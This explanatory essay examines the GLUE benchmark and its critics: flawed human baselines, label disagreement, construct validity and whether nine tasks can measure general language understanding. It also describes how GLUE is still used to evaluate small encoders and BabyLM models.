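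Pay may have mattered as well. The workers on ReCoRD earned an average of $3.60 an hour, compared with $23.75 for the tasks that Wang and colleagues ran themselves. Some labels are also wrong. In one MultiRC item, "Mass of the object" is labeled correct as a factor that affects motion but "The object's mass" is labeled incorrect, so a person who gives the same answer to both will get one wrong.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) points out that honest disagreement can also make a model look superhuman. For example, most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some pedants and officials have argued that it does. A person answers with their own opinion, while a model can learn from the training labels which opinion is more common and score higher by giving that answer.

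Suppose again that readers split 60 to 40, this time in favor of "no", and that the official label is the majority answer of five readers. A model that always predicts "no" will be right about 68% of the time. A second group of five readers will match the first group's majority only 0.683² + 0.317² ≈ 57% of the time, because the majority answer varies in both groups. The model therefore beats people by more than 11 points on these questions without reading any better than they do.

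A lead of a point or two over a human baseline was therefore poor evidence for the second premise. This does not prove that people were better than the models. Declerck and colleagues accept that their criticism leaves that question open, and leading models have improved greatly since 2023.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if success on these tasks predicted success on others. A short language exam is informative about people because someone who can tell what follows from a news report can normally also follow directions and take part in a conversation. But researchers can train a model on the exam's question types, and the model may not gain those other abilities.

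### Can nine tasks stand for general ability?

Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks like GLUE to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms have themes such as carrots and things you find on a wall. At the end, a door labeled "Everything Else" leads outside.

Their main objection is that GLUE's tasks aren't based on any account of what language understanding consists of. The creators chose tasks that were available and interesting to colleagues, so nobody can say how much of the ability the tasks cover. The tasks also combine knowledge of English, which a reader can use in any English text, with knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit. Each dataset also reflects its particular sources and annotators. Adding more tasks wouldn't make the benchmark a complete test of understanding.

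They say GLUE's tasks came from about 30 proposals, but that is how Wang and colleagues chose tasks for SuperGLUE. They also count two similarity tasks, while GLUE has three. These mistakes don't affect the objection, since GLUE's creators also selected from existing datasets.

Every exam is finite, so a benchmark's finite size can't be the whole problem. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand, but only by drawing the thousand at random from a known population. Nobody has a list of all the uses of English from which to draw nine tasks. In his 2020 slides *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, Bowman concedes much the same about individual test items. He notes that random text from the web mostly tests specific knowledge, and that the questions people type into a search engine depend on what they expect the engine to understand.

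Raji and colleagues think that a benchmark should test a specific task in a specific setting, and that researchers should study broader abilities in other ways, such as by analyzing a system's errors or removing its components one at a time. They also accept that GLUE can in principle test one well-defined kind of generality, namely whether knowledge of language gained on one task helps with another.

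### What understanding involves

Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, starts from the fact that people first learn language in face-to-face conversation. He classifies uses of language by how much the participants can interact and how much background they share. A chat between old friends is high on both scales, and an encyclopedia article is low on both. Benchmarks like GLUE test only language of the encyclopedia kind, where the writer can't rely on the reader to ask questions. A test of general understanding would have to include conversation and language tied to a shared situation.

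Schlangen also thinks test designers should explain what they mean by understanding. In his own sketch, a reader combines knowledge of the language with knowledge of the world to build a model of the situation described, and keeps track of what the text has mentioned. In one of his examples, a text says that a company close to bankruptcy has no car, and then that "it was on the verge of collapse". "It" can't refer to the car, because the text has just said there isn't one. In conversation, people also track what the other person knows, and they check and repair their understanding as they go.

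His third requirement is social. When a person says that one statement follows from another, others can ask for reasons and hold the speaker responsible for the answer. A classifier's label comes with no such commitment. Schlangen suggests that language models may be able to model understanding but can't understand. This conclusion depends heavily on the social requirement, which concerns who can take responsibility more than what a system can do. No benchmark score could satisfy it. His first requirement, interaction, is easier to meet, since chatbots now hold long conversations. The lack of interaction is therefore a limitation of GLUE more than of current models.

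Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, question whether "understanding" is one thing. They illustrate this with the word "door". A person with structural understanding can use the word correctly in sentences, one with referential understanding can point to a door, and one with social understanding realizes, when someone carrying a heavy box says "Door!", that they should open it. A person can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. The ability to carry out an instruction, such as doing a backflip, may be a fourth kind.

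Some critics argued that models trained only on text can't really understand language. Sahlgren and Carlsson replied that these critics treat one kind of understanding as the only kind. The same objection applies to people who conclude from a GLUE score that a model understands language. The score is at most evidence of structural understanding, since the tasks don't require a model to point to objects or open doors.

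Sahlgren and Carlsson also claim that many results, from GLUE and other tests, show that language models can detect the symbols and rules of a language reasonably well. This claim is too strong for GLUE. A model pretrained on shuffled sentences lost only a few points on most GLUE tasks, so a high score is weak evidence even of structural understanding. Their better suggestion is to treat linguistic ability as a set of skills, each of which a person or a model can have to varying degrees.

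### The defense: progress and transfer

GLUE's creators can reply that they never offered the score as proof of understanding. Bowman's slides describe a practical purpose for the benchmark. Researchers from outside the field had begun to test new machine-learning methods on language, often on problems that specialists no longer considered important. GLUE gave them data, code and a single score for problems that were still open.

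For this purpose, a benchmark only has to give better methods higher scores. GLUE did that well at first. The strongest baseline without multi-task training or pretraining beyond single words scored 63.7, GPT scored 72.8, and BERT scored over 80. Those differences reflected a real advance in transfer, the use of knowledge from one task or text collection on another. *SuperGLUE* makes the same point, and adds that much work remained toward GLUE's broader goals after models passed the human baseline.

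The defense works for large differences between models. It is weaker for small ones, since copies of BERT with nearly the same MNLI score differed greatly in how they handled subjects and objects. It also fails once scores approach their ceiling. The benchmark's name, which includes the words "general language understanding", encouraged the stronger interpretation that its creators later had to reject.

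### Repairing benchmarks

By 2021, models had approached or passed the human score on all nine GLUE tasks. Bowman and Dahl proposed four requirements for better benchmarks. A higher score should mean that a model is better at the task, the labels should be reliable, the test should detect small differences between models, and it should not reward harmful social biases.

Many researchers had turned to a different solution, collecting only examples that an existing model got wrong. Bowman and Dahl argue that this makes a test hard without making it valid. The test can leave out skills that the existing model has mastered, even if they are essential to the task. It also rewards a new model for making different mistakes from the old one, because it contains few of the examples that the old model got right and the new one would get wrong.

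Their point about small differences is mostly arithmetic. An improvement from 80% to 81% removes one error in 20, and so does an improvement from 98% to 98.1%. But the second is much harder to detect. The number of test items needed to detect a difference *d* between accuracies near *p* grows roughly with

*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

This is 0.16 / 0.01² = 1,600 in the first case and 0.0196 / 0.001² = 19,600 in the second, about 12 times as many. Bowman and Dahl give a factor of around 100, which would be right if the two stronger models disagreed as often as the two weaker ones. Either way, a test must be large to remain useful for very accurate models. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference pairs with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

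They suggest either leaving out examples on which readers legitimately disagree or having models predict the distribution of answers. They would use separate tests to measure social bias. They also advise against having experts write everything, because experts tend to concentrate on phenomena they already know how to describe. Any benchmark based on a list of linguistic rules carries that risk.

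These repairs would strengthen the two premises more than the conclusion. Bowman and Dahl aim for reliable understanding of everyday text in "some specific well-posed task, language variety, and topic domain". Raji and colleagues also want tests with a defined scope, so the two groups agree more than their tone suggests.

### Construct validity

Psychologists call the underlying problem one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term became standard in the 1950s for tests of traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly.

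In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the makers of language model benchmarks deal with construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

| Practice | Share of papers |
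|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers found that 47.8% of the definitions concerned concepts whose meaning is disputed, and that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures describe what the papers reported, so a benchmark could be valid even if its paper gave no evidence of validity. The reviewers also had to use judgment. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

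Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that benchmark makers precisely define the ability being tested, measure its parts separately, sample test items systematically and analyze errors. GLUE does fairly well on error analysis because of its diagnostic set, but poorly on the other three. Its creators never defined understanding, they reused datasets made for different purposes, and the leaderboard ranks models by tenths of a point without error bars.

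*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains how to test for validity with the scores themselves. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest statistical model assumes that model *i*'s score on test *j* is

*x*ᵢⱼ = λⱼ*θ*ᵢ + εᵢⱼ,

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's hidden ability, λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and εᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the score.

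If MNLI and RTE both measure inference, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on SST-2, which uses movie reviews. The first condition is easy to meet because larger models tend to do better on everything. The second is more informative, but testing it requires the separate task scores, which a single GLUE average combines.

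### What researchers use GLUE for now

Leading models have outgrown GLUE. Little room for improvement remains above the human baseline, and part of it is due to doubtful labels. The examples have also been public for years, so a model may have seen them in pretraining. Bean and colleagues describe a general shift from narrow tasks toward broader tests of what models can do.

GLUE's format also suits chatbots poorly. Without fine-tuning, the ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 85.2% on RTE and 64.6% on WiC, while the best fine-tuned systems had reached 96.0% and 77.7%. A leaderboard of this kind would have ranked ChatGPT below specialized systems that could do far less, because scores depend on fitting each dataset's labels.

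Researchers who build small encoders still use GLUE. An encoder turns text into vectors for purposes such as search and classification, and it usually takes little compute to fine-tune. *ModernELECTRA* (November 2026) reports an average GLUE score of 86.0 for a model with 31 million parameters, compared with 83.5 for the similarly sized Ettin. *UltraBERT* (2026) lists 88.9 and 90.8 for larger versions of Ettin, alongside results on search and other tasks. Its own tests reproduced these averages to within 0.2 points.

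These averages omit WNLI and come from the development sets. *ModernELECTRA* reports each task's best score from a search over 40 combinations of settings, which tends to make the scores slightly too high. The averages are still useful for comparing encoders tested in the same way, but comparing them with human scores would be misleading. Without WNLI, the crowd workers of 2019 averaged about 86 or 87, depending on the choice of metrics, so a model less than a tenth the size of the larger BERT now gets roughly the human score.

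The BabyLM challenge uses some of GLUE's tasks to study how a system can learn language from about as much text as a person encounters. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) invite teams to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track. Teams can also enter a new track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese.

According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the official English evaluation includes fine-tuning on four GLUE tasks (RTE, MRPC, QQP and MNLI, but not CoLA) and three from SuperGLUE. Other parts test models without fine-tuning, for example on BLiMP's minimal pairs, or compare them with people's reading times and the ages at which children learn words. The organizers can therefore measure grammatical knowledge before a model sees any labels, and use the GLUE tasks to test how well what it learned from limited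 text transfers to a new task.
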